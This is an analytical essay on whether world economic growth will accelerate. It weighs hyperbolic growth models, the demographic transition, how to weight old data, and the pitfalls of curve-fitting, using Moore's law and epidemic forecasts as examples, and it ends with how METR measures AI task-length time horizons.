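The recent slowdown looks trivial in calendar years because the ancient one lasted 24 times as long, but it is three times as long as the ancient one when measured in doublings.

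Doublings are the right measure for testing the hyperbolic equation, because in it growth depends on the size of the economy, not on the passage of time. Output rose so little in the twelve centuries before 1000 that the equation predicts hardly any acceleration over that period. Since 1970 the economy has become more than five times as large, so the equation predicts that growth should have become two and a half times as fast, but it has slowed. Measuring history in doublings, as Christiano prefers, therefore makes the recent slowdown more serious.

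Calendar years would be the better measure if slowdowns came from events whose length does not depend on the size of the economy, such as plagues, wars or the collapse of an empire. Half a century would then be a short interruption. But the world economy has suffered no disaster since 1970 comparable to the Black Death or the fall of Rome, so such events do not explain the recent slowdown. The ancient precedent is also doubtful, because it depends on population estimates for two distant dates, either of which could easily be wrong by half.

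The frontier economies have gone much longer without acceleration, about 120 years by Davidson's count, while their income per person rose 10- to 15-fold, depending on the starting date. Roodman also fitted his equation to income per person in France, as a stand-in for the frontier, and estimated B at about 0.95. At that value, a tenfold rise in income should make growth about nine times as fast, raising it from 2% a year to roughly 18%. Roodman considers the equation better suited to total output than to income per person, so this is not a fair test of his main model. The comparison still suggests that whatever ended the acceleration reached the richest countries around 1900, not in the 1960s.

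### How the loop worked, and where it broke

Davidson uses one feedback loop to explain both the long acceleration and its end. A new idea, such as a better plough, lets the same land yield more food. More food keeps more children alive, and a larger population has more ideas. Each round makes the next one faster. Living standards hardly improve because the extra people absorb the extra output. This matches the ancient estimates, in which nearly all growth in output is growth in population.

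In the demographic transition, which Davidson dates to around 1880 in frontier countries, richer families began to have fewer children. Roodman describes an explanation by the economist Oded Galor, in which better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer led to more people who could have ideas. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

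The timing fits reasonably well. Growth in the frontier countries stopped accelerating within a few decades of their transition. Other countries went through it later, so world population growth kept rising until 1963, and world output growth peaked at about the same time.

Most of the slowdown in world output growth comes from slower population growth. Between 1960 and 1975, output grew by about 4.6% a year on Christiano's figures, while population grew by about 2%. Output is now growing by 3.1% a year and population by 0.83%. Slower population growth accounts for about 1.2 points of the 1.5-point fall in output growth. Output per person is growing almost as fast as it was then, at about 2.3% a year compared with 2.6%, though some of that growth comes from poorer countries catching up.

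Whether the loop makes growth accelerate depends on two numbers. The first, a, is the share of production that comes from inputs that grow when output grows. The second, d, measures how quickly research gets harder. When technology improves by 1%, a dollar spent on research adds d% less to technology than before.

A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% directly. The extra output pays for more of the inputs that grow with it, which adds a further a%, then a²%, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − a) per cent, and research spending rises by the same proportion. Research has to overcome the d% loss in what each dollar achieves. It also has to produce a 1% larger improvement, because the same percentage growth now starts from a higher level. Growth therefore accelerates if

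1/(1 − a) > 1 + d, which is the same as d < a/(1 − a)

Roodman derives a more general version of this condition. In his example economy, machines, skills and people each contribute 0.3 of production, and natural resources, which are fixed, contribute 0.1. The table shows the condition for different parts of that economy.

| Inputs that grow with output | Share a | Growth accelerates if d is below |
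|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Machines and skills | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Machines, skills and people | 0.9 | 9 |

Roodman estimates d at about 3, using the methods of the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on American data for 1930 to 2015. At that value, growth accelerates only if population responds to output. The demographic transition moves the economy from the bottom row to the middle one. Since then, steady growth has depended on countries putting a growing share of their people into research.

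The shares in this example are only illustrative, and nobody has measured d for the Middle Ages. Garfinkel's doubts about whether population drove earlier growth also apply, since Britain industrialized before the far more populous China. But the example shows that a single mechanism can produce both thousands of years of acceleration and a century of steady growth, which makes that mechanism a better explanation than either trend alone.

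Roodman warns that declaring a complete structural break between past and present risks adding unnecessary assumptions. The warning is fair when the only evidence for a break is that the curve stopped fitting. Here the evidence is independent, because demographers can count births without using gross world product. The link that broke is also the one that made the population curve bend upwards.

If this account is right, the slowdown will not end by itself, as earlier ones did when more output still meant more people. Anyone who extends Christiano's list of shrinking doubling times is therefore assuming that something else will speed up growth as rising births used to.

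### Whether AI could replace the missing link

Davidson's candidate is AI that can substitute very effectively for human labour in ordinary production and research. More ideas would again lead to more output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Building computers takes much less time than raising children, so this loop could also run faster than the old one.

In the table's terms, machines would take over part of people's current share. With d at 3, growth starts to accelerate once a passes 0.75. To reach that point in Roodman's illustrative economy, machines and skills would have to take over half of the 0.3 that people contribute. Partial automation could therefore be enough, but a small amount would not.

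Davidson also finds that many models designed to explain steady growth predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. Adding machines normally brings diminishing returns. If machines contribute 0.3 of production and the number of workers is fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only 23%, because there are not enough people to run them. If machines also do the workers' jobs, doubling them nearly doubles output, and the extra output can buy more machines.

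This makes the forecast conditional on AI, so it is no longer a simple extrapolation. MIT makes a related point in its summary of *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, a 2026 working paper by Daron Acemoglu and three other economists. According to the summary, future growth will depend on technology and policy choices as well as demographic change, and economies may respond to ageing differently in the age of artificial intelligence than in past decades.

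The condition above already allows for research getting harder, which is a common reason to object that even a vast number of artificial researchers might achieve little. With d at 3, a doubling of technology cuts what each dollar of research adds to an eighth. If machines took over everything people contribute, growth would still accelerate, because research spending would rise more than eightfold. Diminishing returns would prevent acceleration in that economy only if d were above 9, three times the American estimate. The case for acceleration is much weaker if automation is partial. With a at 0.8, a d of 4 would be enough to stop the acceleration, and the estimate of 3 is not precise enough to rule out 4.

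The objection about tasks that machines cannot do is more serious, because it challenges the assumption that each input's share stays fixed. When machines make something cheap, people spend a smaller part of their income on it, as they did with corn. The tasks that still need people then become a larger part of the economy, and the value of a could fall back below 0.75 even as automation spreads.

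Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work and machines take over 90 of them. Even if the machines are instant and free, each unit still takes 10 hours of human work, so the same workforce can produce at most ten times as much. This one-time rise amounts to a little over three doublings, and growth slows again once it is complete.

But even if unautomated tasks limit output to a tenfold rise, that rise could happen quickly. If it took twenty years, output would grow by about 12% a year. If it took eight, growth would be about 33% a year, which meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth. Unautomated tasks would therefore rule out a long run of ever-shorter doublings, but not necessarily the first three in Christiano's schedule. Much would depend on how quickly firms adopted the machines and whether the remaining tenth could be automated after all.

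Davidson finds some of the objections partly convincing and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also considers stagnation plausible. Both outcomes follow from the same feedback loop, in which growth accelerates if machines can replace people and fades if they cannot. This account therefore gives the least support to steady long-run growth at today's rate.

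## How much weight old observations should get

If the demographic transition changed how the world economy grows, figures from before it describe a partly different process, but that alone is not enough reason to discard them. Adding older data reduces the error that comes from chance variation in a small number of observations, though it can increase the error that comes from using observations of a process that has since changed.

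### Noise against bias

Economists call a lasting change in the process behind a series a structural break. The standard advice is to estimate a forecasting model only from data after the latest break, but *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that this is often not the best choice. Including data from before a break biases the estimate but also reduces random error, and if the break is small, that reduction can outweigh the bias.

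Suppose a country's average growth rate changed ten years ago, and growth in single years typically differs from the average by 2 percentage points. A forecaster who uses only the ten years since the change has an unbiased estimate of the current average, with a typical error of 0.63 points (2 divided by the square root of 10). Including older years changes the expected squared error to

(share of old years × size of the break)² + 2² / (total number of years)

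The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for breaks of three sizes.

| Old years added to the ten new ones | Break of 0.5 points | Break of 1 point | Break of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.62 |

With a break of half a point, adding forty old years reduces the error by about a fifth. With a break of two points, the same forty years make it more than twice as large. If n is the number of years since the break, the error is smallest when

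share of old years = (yearly scatter)² / (2 × n × (size of the break)²)

For a break of one point this is 20%, or two to three old years alongside the ten new ones. If the formula gives 1 or more, the forecaster should use all the available old data. Old observations are therefore most useful when the break is small and recent. Pesaran and Timmermann also found that they are more useful when less noisy than the new ones. For world output, however, the oldest figures are the least reliable.

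A forecaster rarely knows when a break happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several methods on simulated data, running each experiment 5,000 times. Using an estimated break to calculate the best share of old data to keep generally did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because the break was poorly estimated. When a large break came halfway through 100 observations, using all of them roughly doubled the squared forecast error compared with dropping those before the estimated break. When there was no break, methods that allowed for one increased the squared error by at most about 3%. For small breaks, averaging the forecasts from many starting dates worked particularly well. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, kept every observation but gave each interval between breaks its own weight, which also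 reduced the error in simulations.

These results are a reason for caution about old data, but the simulations tested forecasts only one step ahead, with at least 25 observations after the break. The world economy has doubled only about two and a half times since 1970.

The weight old data should get also depends on what they are used to estimate. The first millennium's growth of 0.05% a year is no use for estimating today's average growth rate, but Roodman uses the ancient figures to estimate the scale exponent B. However slow ancient growth was, those figures add no bias if B has stayed the same, but they add a lot if the demographic transition reduced B to zero or below. The best weight therefore depends on how much B has changed, and whether it has changed at all is disputed.

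### How errors grow with distance

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how much a longer record helps when the trend has no break. They studied the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels, which tend to fall by a roughly constant percentage a year. In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock with a lasting effect.

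A forecaster estimates the fixed amount by averaging the last m yearly changes and then extends it τ years ahead. Two things make the forecast wrong. New shocks accumulate, and if each has variance K², together they contribute τ × K². The estimated trend is also slightly off, with variance K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies that error by τ and its variance by τ². The total is

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

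The table gives this variance in units of K².

| Years ahead (τ) | 5 past changes | 50 past changes | 150 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 10.7 |
| 75 | 1,200 | 188 | 113 |

The length of the record hardly matters for next year's forecast. Using 50 past changes instead of 5 reduces the variance of a ten-year forecast from 30 to 12. No record, however long, could bring it below 10, because future shocks are unknowable. A short record is nearly useless for forecasting 2100, even if the trend never changes.

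Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with the known costs. Using five past changes for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model matched the errors once Farmer and Lafond allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. When they increased the number of past changes from 4 to 16, the errors fell about as much as they should if the trends were stable. Some technologies had structural breaks, but these were not large or common enough for older data to make the forecasts worse on average.

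This is good evidence for using more history, at least over a few decades, but it is weaker than it looks because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One of these was nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. Many of the series also cover only 15 or 20 years. Farmer and Lafond note that over longer periods computers seem to have improved at a rising percentage rate, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for about 50 years or less.

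The formula assumes that the trend has not changed. If old data bias the estimated yearly change, the expected squared error becomes

K² × τ + τ² × (K²/m + bias²)

The forecast distance multiplies the bias and the noise in the estimated trend by the same factor, τ². How much history we use affects only the part in brackets, which does not contain τ, so in this model the amount of history that gives the best forecast for next year also gives the best forecast for 2100. Looking further ahead increases the error from a bad choice, but it does not favour either old or recent data.

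### Davidson's attempts to weigh the two records

Davidson tried to combine the long acceleration of world output with its recent slow growth. He objected that forecasts from Roodman's model ignore the slow growth and start from about 7% a year. He also objected that the model gives ancient figures less weight only because they are uncertain, and makes no allowance for how different the ancient economy was from today's.

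Davidson therefore built a simpler model that starts from actual growth. He divides history into periods in which output rises 1.6-fold and calculates how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To forecast the next period, he picks one of these past changes at random and applies it to the current growth rate. For example, if growth is 4% and he draws a 25% rise, growth becomes 5%. He then repeats this for later periods. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% with each doubling of output.

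If the model starts from actual growth, the median date for the start of explosive growth moves from 2043 to 2084. (Roodman's paper gives 2047 instead of 2043 because it dates infinite output, while Davidson dates the first year of growth above 30% in the same model.) Most of this delay follows from the formula for the time left, 1 / (B × growth rate). With B at 0.55, the time left is about 26 years at 7% growth and about 61 years at 3%.

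Davidson then gave older observations less weight. In his preferred version, an observation's weight falls by a tenth each time output halves going back in time.

| Weight kept per halving of output | Weight of 1940 | Weight of 1820 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Median date of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2084 |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 49% | 2088 |
| 90% (preferred) | 73% | 53% | 23% | 2093 |
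| 85% | 61% | 38% | 10% | 2105 |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 4% | 2130 |

The preferred discount delays the median by only nine years. Davidson's choice of period matters more. If each period is a full doubling instead of a 1.6-fold rise, the median under that discount moves from 2093 to 2075.

The preferred discount is also milder than it sounds. With one observation per doubling, it still gives those from before 1820 roughly two-fifths of the total weight. Davidson rejects discounts of 80% or more because he thinks they make the last 50 years overwhelmingly important. But an 80% discount gives observations since 1940 only about half of the total weight, which does not seem extreme for a forecast of the modern economy.

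Davidson also settles much of the question in advance by discounting per halving of output. Going back from 2000 to 1940, output halves about three times, so 1940 gets a weight of 73%. A forecaster who gave 1940 the same weight but discounted by calendar time would give 1820 a weight of 39% and 3000 BCE a weight of about four parts in a trillion. Someone who thinks that institutions and technology make the distant past irrelevant, however little output rose in between, has no reason to discount by output.

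A smooth discount also can't represent a sudden break. If the demographic transition ended the old feedback loop, observations from before it should lose much of their weight at that point, rather than a tenth per halving. Davidson says his adjustments don't address this objection.

He also tried leaving out the oldest data entirely. The table shows the median date of explosive growth for each starting date.

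| Data start in | Roodman's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

The chance of explosive growth by 2100 is above one half only if the data start in 1300 or earlier. Davidson warns that Roodman's model fits data starting in 1300 or later badly, so the dates it predicts from them could easily move by decades. Despite the long dispute over the ancient figures, dropping everything before the year 1 changes the median date by only eight years in Roodman's model and one year in Davidson's.

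Old data without modern data give late dates too. Fitted only to figures up to 1600, Roodman's model gives a median of 2951 and Davidson's gives 2166. In Roodman's model, the estimate of B from these early figures is 0.18, but it rises to 0.50 if the series starts in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE. Neither the data before 1600 nor the data since 1800 are enough on their own to make explosive growth this century more likely than not. That forecast requires data on both the slow growth of the past and the fast growth of the present, and it assumes that one continuous process connects them, which Garfinkel disputes.

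Davidson thinks his model is too conservative in one respect, because a slow period permanently lowers all later growth, whereas in Roodman's model its only lasting effect is lower output. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between, with some return towards the long trend. His preferred version gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 70% chance by 2200, and about a 15% chance that it never comes. The model adds each growth change it picks back into the list it draws from, so a run of slow periods makes further slow periods more likely. Without this feature, the chance that explosive growth never comes falls to zero, although the median date moves by only three years.

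### Whether distant forecasts should use older data

The formula for a biased trend gives no reason to prefer older data just because a forecast is distant. Davidson's rule that the long record should count for more in distant forecasts therefore needs some further reason, and there are two plausible ones.

The recent slowdown may be temporary. If the long pattern predicts 7% growth, actual growth is 3%, and half of any gap closes every twenty years, growth would reach 5% in twenty years and 6% in forty, even if the predicted rate stayed at 7%. The recent trend would then forecast growth better for the next few years, but the long pattern would do better after that. However, the gap has widened since 1975, because growth has stayed roughly level while the rate predicted by the hyperbolic equation has risen.

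Growth may instead change repeatedly. If there is a 1% chance each year that present conditions will end, they have a 90% chance of lasting ten years but only a 47% chance of lasting 75. A forecast for 2100 should then rely less on the recent trend and more on how growth has changed in the past. This justifies a wider range of forecasts, including both slower and faster growth, but not a return to one particular curve, because the conditions that replace today's may not resemble those of 1700.

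Davidson's model comes close to this second use of history, since it samples from past changes in growth instead of extending a fixed equation. That seems a better way to use old data when the equation is in doubt. But the past changes were mostly increases, and many came from the period when more output led to more people. If that link caused the increases and has gone for good, they don't become more relevant in a longer forecast.

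### Mixing an old pattern with a broken one

A forecaster who is unsure whether the old pattern has broken can assign a probability to each possibility. Suppose the forecaster starts with even odds, and the recent data are four times as likely if the pattern has broken as if it still holds. The odds become four to one that it has broken, which leaves a 20% probability that it still holds.

The table below illustrates two simple cases, with output given as a multiple of today's. In the first, the old pattern continues, with B at 0.55 and growth starting at 3.1%. In the second, the pattern has broken and growth stays at 3.1%.

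| Years ahead | Old pattern | Broken pattern | Average, with 20% on the old pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.37 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 32 | 4.7 | 10 |

The old pattern barely affects the ten-year forecast. After fifty years, its probability is still 20%, but it contributes more than half of the average because its forecast has moved so far from the other one. This explains much of the appeal of Davidson's rule.

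Averaging the output forecast under each pattern eventually becomes useless. The old pattern reaches infinite output after 59 years, so giving it even a one in a million probability makes the average infinite from then on. Estimating the probability of a particular outcome avoids this problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the old pattern still holds. If it does, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 might be 60%, allowing for the possibility that the pattern fails at higher growth rates. If it has ended, the chance might be 1%. The combined chance is then about 13%, and 12 of those 13 points come from the old pattern, even though the forecaster thinks it has probably ended.

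These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The fall in birth rates is separate evidence of a break. If it raises the odds of a break by another factor of ten, the probability that the old pattern still holds falls to 2.4%, and the chance of explosive growth also falls to about 2.4%. But growth could still accelerate after a break. If something new, such as AI that replaces workers, raises the chance of explosive growth after a break from 1% to 10%, the combined chance rises to about 11%. Most of that 11% comes from a judgement about AI rather than from the old data.

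Davidson reached his overall estimate mainly in this way. In 2021, he put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. He gave a 45% chance that AI able to do any remote job would exist by 2080, and about a 60% chance that AI able to replace human workers would cause explosive growth. He added that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

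## How a curve fitted to a few doublings can mislead

Forecasters must choose a type of curve as well as decide how to weight old and new data, and a few doublings give them very little help with that choice of curve. The table compares an exponential, which doubles once per period, with two S-curves, which slow down as they approach a ceiling. All three start at 1 and grow at almost the same rate at first.

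| Periods | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | S-curve with ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three periods, the exponential is only 7% above the S-curve with ceiling 100, so measurement errors of 10% can hide the difference. A forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same points, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. An exponential that multiplies by 1.96 each period instead of 2 stays within about 1% of that S-curve throughout.

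Suppose someone takes one measurement per period, each with a typical error of 10%, and the points fall exactly on the S-curve with ceiling 100. After three periods, these data are only 1.01 times as probable under the S-curve as under the best-fitting exponential. After five periods they are 1.5 times as probable, and after seven about 370 times. By then the S-curve is past its midpoint and growth has obviously slowed.

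A longer record does not solve this problem, because such an S-curve grows at its initial rate multiplied by (1 − size / ceiling). A ceiling therefore affects growth noticeably only when the economy gets fairly close to it. If world output had a ceiling at 100 times its present level, growth would now be 3.07% a year instead of 3.10%, and nobody could detect the difference from a record of past doublings. But the hyperbolic curve with B at 0.55 reaches 30% growth at about 60 times present output, where the same ceiling would cut growth to 12%.

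### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

Epidemics are a good test of this problem because the outcome is known within weeks. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of Covid-19 under lockdown to Spain's case figures up to 29 March 2020. In their model, a strict enough lockdown makes active cases peak and fall, while a weaker one only slows their growth. The curve bends downwards at first in both cases.

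The model matched the past well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that cases would peak under the existing measures. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the low probability was not necessarily a mistake.

Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise on artificial, error-free data from an epidemic that the lockdown would not control. The fit, which used only the growth phase, gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would do so. With perfect data, the fit could nearly determine whether cases would peak, but its forecasts of case numbers still varied widely. Slowing growth alone did not show whether a peak would follow. Similarly, the slower growth of world output since the 1970s could mean that output is approaching a ceiling or that growth has moved to a lower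 but steady rate.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that the problem is general. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about what will eventually slow it. Some S-curves are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements up to that point would not reveal where the ceiling is.

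Software will fit an S-curve to early data anyway, and its estimate of the ceiling tends to be about twice the current level. For the S-curve with ceiling 100, the estimate would be about 15 after three periods and 49 after five. A forecaster who trusted these estimates would repeatedly predict that growth was about to slow. Such forecasts have often failed. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world oil production to peak between 1985 and 2000, but it was still rising when Sandberg and colleagues wrote. The review *Forecasting* (2020) also warns that fitted S-curves tend to underestimate the ceiling, and reports the view that no estimate made before the curve's midpoint can be trusted.

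A curve fitted to a few doublings therefore cannot establish the ceiling that some people expect or the date of the explosion that others expect. Because of the same ambiguity, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) could fit an S-curve to measurements of AI abilities that other researchers had fitted with an exponential.

Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the underlying process. In a simulation with a true ceiling of 1, their average estimate improved from 0.88 to 1.04 when they supplied the correct growth rate. This gives their recommendation only limited support, because they had also set the program to assume a ceiling between 0 and 2. The midpoint of that range is the true ceiling, so estimates that ignored the data would have been even closer on average.

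### Choosing an explosion date by choosing an equation

Accelerating curves have the same weakness. The next table shows three economies that start with an output of 1 and double about three times in 65 years. In the first, growth starts at 1.6% a year and rises by 0.05 percentage points every year. In the second, the growth rate is 2% times the square root of output, which is the hyperbolic equation with B at 0.5. In the third, the growth rate is 1.51% plus 0.61% times output, which is the form Roodman uses, with B at 1 and a constant added.

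| | Growth rises 0.05 points a year | Growth is 2% × √output | Growth is 1.51% + 0.61% × output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in year 20 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Output in year 40 | 2.83 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Output in year 60 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Output in year 80 | 18 | 25 | 64 |
| Growth passes 30% | year 568 | year 93 | year 79 |
| Output becomes infinite | never | year 100 | year 82 |

For the first 65 years, the three economies stay within 7% of one another, so someone with slightly inaccurate data for that period could defend any of the three equations. They would then expect explosive growth in 14 years, 28 years or five centuries, depending on the equation they chose.

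Shrinking doubling times do not imply that an explosion date exists. If each doubling takes half as long as the last (40 years, then 20, 10, 5 and so on), the times add up to 80 years, and the quantity becomes infinite by then. If the nth doubling instead takes 40/n years (40, 20, 13.3, 10 and so on), the times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. Both sequences start with 40 and 20, so the first two doublings cannot distinguish them.

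In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains that modellers usually make the growth rate depend on a power of the level. This guarantees that growth, if it accelerates, will reach infinity at a finite date. If the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of the level, growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity. Roodman notes that a 1988 model of population and technology by the economist Ronald Lee also produces curves of this kind.

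Ord also shows why slow feedback, which Roodman said his equation omits, would keep output finite. If each round of improvement takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. This limit is less reassuring about explosive growth, since growth could pass 30% a year long before the length of a round began to matter.

### Moore's ten further doublings

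One famous forecast successfully extended a handful of doublings. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore 1965), Gordon Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components on five of the company's products. According to EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*, these products ran from a single transistor in 1959 to a counter with 58 components in about 1965. That is almost six doublings in six years. Moore extended the line for ten more years and forecast chips with 65,000 components by 1975.

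The most complex chip on his 1975 graph had about 32,000 components, so the number had doubled nine times instead of the predicted ten. An error of a factor of two is an excellent result after a 500-fold rise. But nobody could have ruled out a ceiling of a few thousand components using only the five points.

Moore had other grounds for ruling it out. Existing methods could already fit about 250,000 components into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only a quarter of that area. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making nearly every chip work, and he argued that flat chips could shed their heat. Manufacturers also had a reason to keep adding components, because the cost per component was then lowest on chips with about 50 components, and that number was rising quickly. Moore also knew about products that customers did not, since the last point on his graph, according to Mollick (2006), came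 from a chip that Fairchild had not yet released.

Moore used even more of this kind of knowledge when he revised his forecast ten years later. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the 65,000-fold rise implied by yearly doubling since 1959 into three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "cleverness", mainly wasting less of the chip's surface. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space, so Moore expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. He predicted the pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

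The slowdown Moore predicted came sooner than he expected. He thought yearly doubling would last a few more years because he knew that Intel, the company he had co-founded, was developing denser memory chips. Radiation from the packaging material corrupted the data in those chips, Intel never sold them, and the pace slowed at once. Twenty years later, Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, blamed his mistake on having "too much information".

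Moore also found in 1995 that progress had followed the combined trend of larger chips and finer lines more closely than his two-year rule. Those two causes had produced a 640-fold rise in 16 years, or one doubling every 1.7 years. Over the next twenty years, that pace gives a rise of about 3,000-fold, compared with a million-fold for yearly doubling. Separating the causes was therefore far more useful than extending the original line of yearly doublings.

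In the same paper, Moore extended another trend to show that it had to end. If chip sales kept growing at their historical rate, they would make up 1% of world output by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He concluded that the industry's growth would have to slow fairly soon. He knew the ceiling in advance, because chip sales could not exceed world output, whereas the ceiling of an S-curve is unknown in its early stages.

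Moore's success is also a poor precedent for world output because his forecast helped bring about the growth it predicted, whereas no one manages the world economy to keep it on a hyperbolic curve. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* describes how chip makers came to treat the trend as a target and feared falling behind competitors who met it.

### Choices made before the fitting

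Even Moore's forecast depended on which data point he started from. A line through the first and last of his five points gives about 50,000 components in 1975. Leaving out the 1959 transistor raises this to 67,000, while starting from the 1963 chip lowers it to 20,000. The actual figure fell within that range, but a forecaster in 1965 could not have known which starting point would work best. Christiano's list is much more sensitive to this choice, since starting in 1960 reverses its trend.

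People also remember the trends that lasted. Suppose a thousand quantities are doubling regularly, and half of the surviving trends break at each further doubling. About one will survive ten more doublings by luck, and it will look like a law. Moore's trend had an engineering basis, but Mollick argues that its reputation for accuracy also depends heavily on later revisions. The name "Moore's law" covers a series of different rules, each adopted when the previous one stopped fitting.

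Mollick also notes that Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that few products of those years came close to the limit of what was possible, and Mollick says that including them would have put points below the line. The omission may matter less than this suggests, because EEJournal lists Fairchild chips with 125 components in about 1966 and roughly 264 in about 1967, almost exactly where yearly doubling from a single transistor would put them. But Moore's colleague picked these chips to illustrate the trend, so they are not a fair sample either.

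The choice of measure can matter just as much. Moore began with the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. By the early 1980s people applied his law mainly to memory chips, and later also to processor speed. A change of scale can also make slowing growth look steady. On the S-curve with ceiling 100, the ratio of the distance already covered to the distance left keeps doubling every period, even as the curve flattens. Likewise, productivity that rises by equal amounts grows steadily in absolute terms but slows in percentage terms.

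Some graphs of world output also build the end date into the time axis. Davidson reproduces one that spaces years by the logarithm of the time left until 2050, so 1250, 1650, 1850, 1950 and 2000 are equally far apart. A hyperbolic curve that ends in 2050 appears as a straight line on this axis. In Roodman's version, the line fits so well that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like "gentle undulations".

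Both explain how they chose the axis, but the graph can still mislead. Every rising straight line on it reaches infinity in 2050, whatever its slope, because 2050 is infinitely far along the axis. Steady growth appears to level off. At 3% a year, output rises 4.4-fold from 1950 to 2000, 2.1-fold from 2000 to 2025 and 1.4-fold from 2025 to the middle of 2037, but all three periods take up the same width.

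A straight line is not good evidence for the chosen date either. In the earlier example, where growth is 2% times the square root of output, output becomes infinite in year 100. Yet the first 65 years stay within about 4% of a straight line even on a graph whose axis ends in year 120. Roodman's forecast does not depend on his graph, because he estimates the explosion date separately.

Philosophers of science call the underlying difficulty the curve-fitting problem, a version of the older problem of induction. Any finite set of points lies on infinitely many curves. The values 1, 2, 4 and 8 fit an exponential that continues with 16, but they also fit a cubic equation that continues with 15, and other equations can give any next value. The usual advice is to choose the simplest curve, but which curve is simplest depends on the variables plotted. The exponential becomes a straight line when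 the logarithm of output is plotted, the S-curve when the logarithm of the ratio of distance covered to distance left is plotted, and the hyperbolic curve with B at 0.5 when 1 divided by the square root of output is plotted. To choose between these variables, a forecaster needs to know something about what drives the growth, as Moore did about chips.

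## A recent test: how fast AI task lengths double

World output takes about twenty years to double, so nobody will know for decades whether Christiano or his critics were right. But the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles in months. At the start of 2026, forecasters could extend either a six-year record of these doublings or a faster recent trend, and within the year it was fairly clear which worked better.

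### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures an AI system by its time horizon, the length of task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. The AI usually works several times faster.

Most of the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

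METR fits a curve to these results, which Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, sets out. In a slightly rearranged form it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the system should succeed on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. These rates are averages over quite different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but of the tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

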